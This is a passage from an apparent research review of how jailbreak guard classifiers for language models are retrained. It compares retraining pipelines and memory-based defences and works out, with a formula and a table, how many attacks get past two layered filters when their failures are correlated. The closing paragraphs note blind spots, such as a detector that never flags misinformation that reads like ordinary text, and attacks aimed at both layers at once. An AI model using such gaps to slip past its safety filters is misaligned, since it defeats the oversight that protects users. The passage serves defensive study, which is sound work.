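SESG provides the best evidence for the training steps. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor uses it to update a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and benign examples, and SESG retrains the guard on these and the data it kept from earlier rounds. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15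 new threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to the human team after SESG had failed twice.

The retrained guard also stayed effective against old threats. On harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, its F1 rose from 72.7% to 96.7% after the first update and was still 96.2% after five more. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) similarly reports that a guard updated on ten attacks in turn reached a 100% defence success rate on all of them.

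If retraining takes a day, a memory is needed only for that day and the time it takes to collect enough examples. The memory may still be worthwhile if a new jailbreak spreads quickly, but the benefit is much smaller than for a developer who needs weeks to update a guard.

EvoSafety comes closest to testing the combination. Further training on the held-out attacks lowered ASR in Steer mode from 7.4% to 1.8%, and adding entries afterwards lowered it to 1.2%. But the proposed order is to add entries first and train afterwards. The researchers did not report how the original defence model would have performed on those attacks with new entries alone, so the experiment cannot show how much protection a memory would give while developers prepare the training run.

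### When a second layer helps

An operator can also run a memory-based guard and a trained classifier together permanently and block any request that either one rejects. An attack then succeeds only if both layers, A and B, miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The last term is the share of A's failures that B also misses. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly refuses 3% of benign requests. The table shows the results for 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign requests.

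| Layers | Attacks admitted | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 30 |
| Two layers, independent errors | 10 | 59 |
| Two layers, fully shared errors | 100 | 30 |

If the two layers err independently, the second cuts successful attacks by 90% but almost doubles false refusals. When both layers make exactly the same errors, adding the second only increases the computation for every request.

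Real systems fall somewhere in between. If both layers miss a share p of attacks and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, even a correlation of 0.3 raises the number of admitted attacks from 10 to 37.

The experiment on Tulu-2 by Rao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the failures of safety training and a classifier overlap. If the two defences failed independently, their separate ASRs of 2.3% and 2.4% would give a combined rate of about 0.06%, or one of the 2,000 harmful prompts. The measured rate was 0.7%, or about 14 prompts. The combined false refusal rate was close to the sum of the separate rates, although the small number of benign prompts makes this less reliable. The two defences therefore missed many of the same attacks but apparently wrongly refused few of the same benign prompts. Combining them would be more useful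 if the reverse were true.

Layers are likely to share failures if they learn from the same source. In EvoSafety, Qwen3Guard's judgements shape the defence model's weights and probably also determine which attacks enter the bank. If Qwen3Guard does not detect a kind of harm, both the model and the bank could miss it. AdaptiveGuard has a similar weakness, because it updates only when a detector flags a prompt as unusual. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which reads like ordinary text. The detector never flagged these prompts, and F1 stayed at 18.8%. A memory that relied on the same detector would not have stored them either.

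Training a guard on the memory's entries could increase this overlap, since both layers would then be based on the same attacks. Developers can measure the overlap by running the second layer on the attacks that got past the first. Tests with published attacks will probably underestimate it, though, because attacks designed for layered filters target both layers at once.
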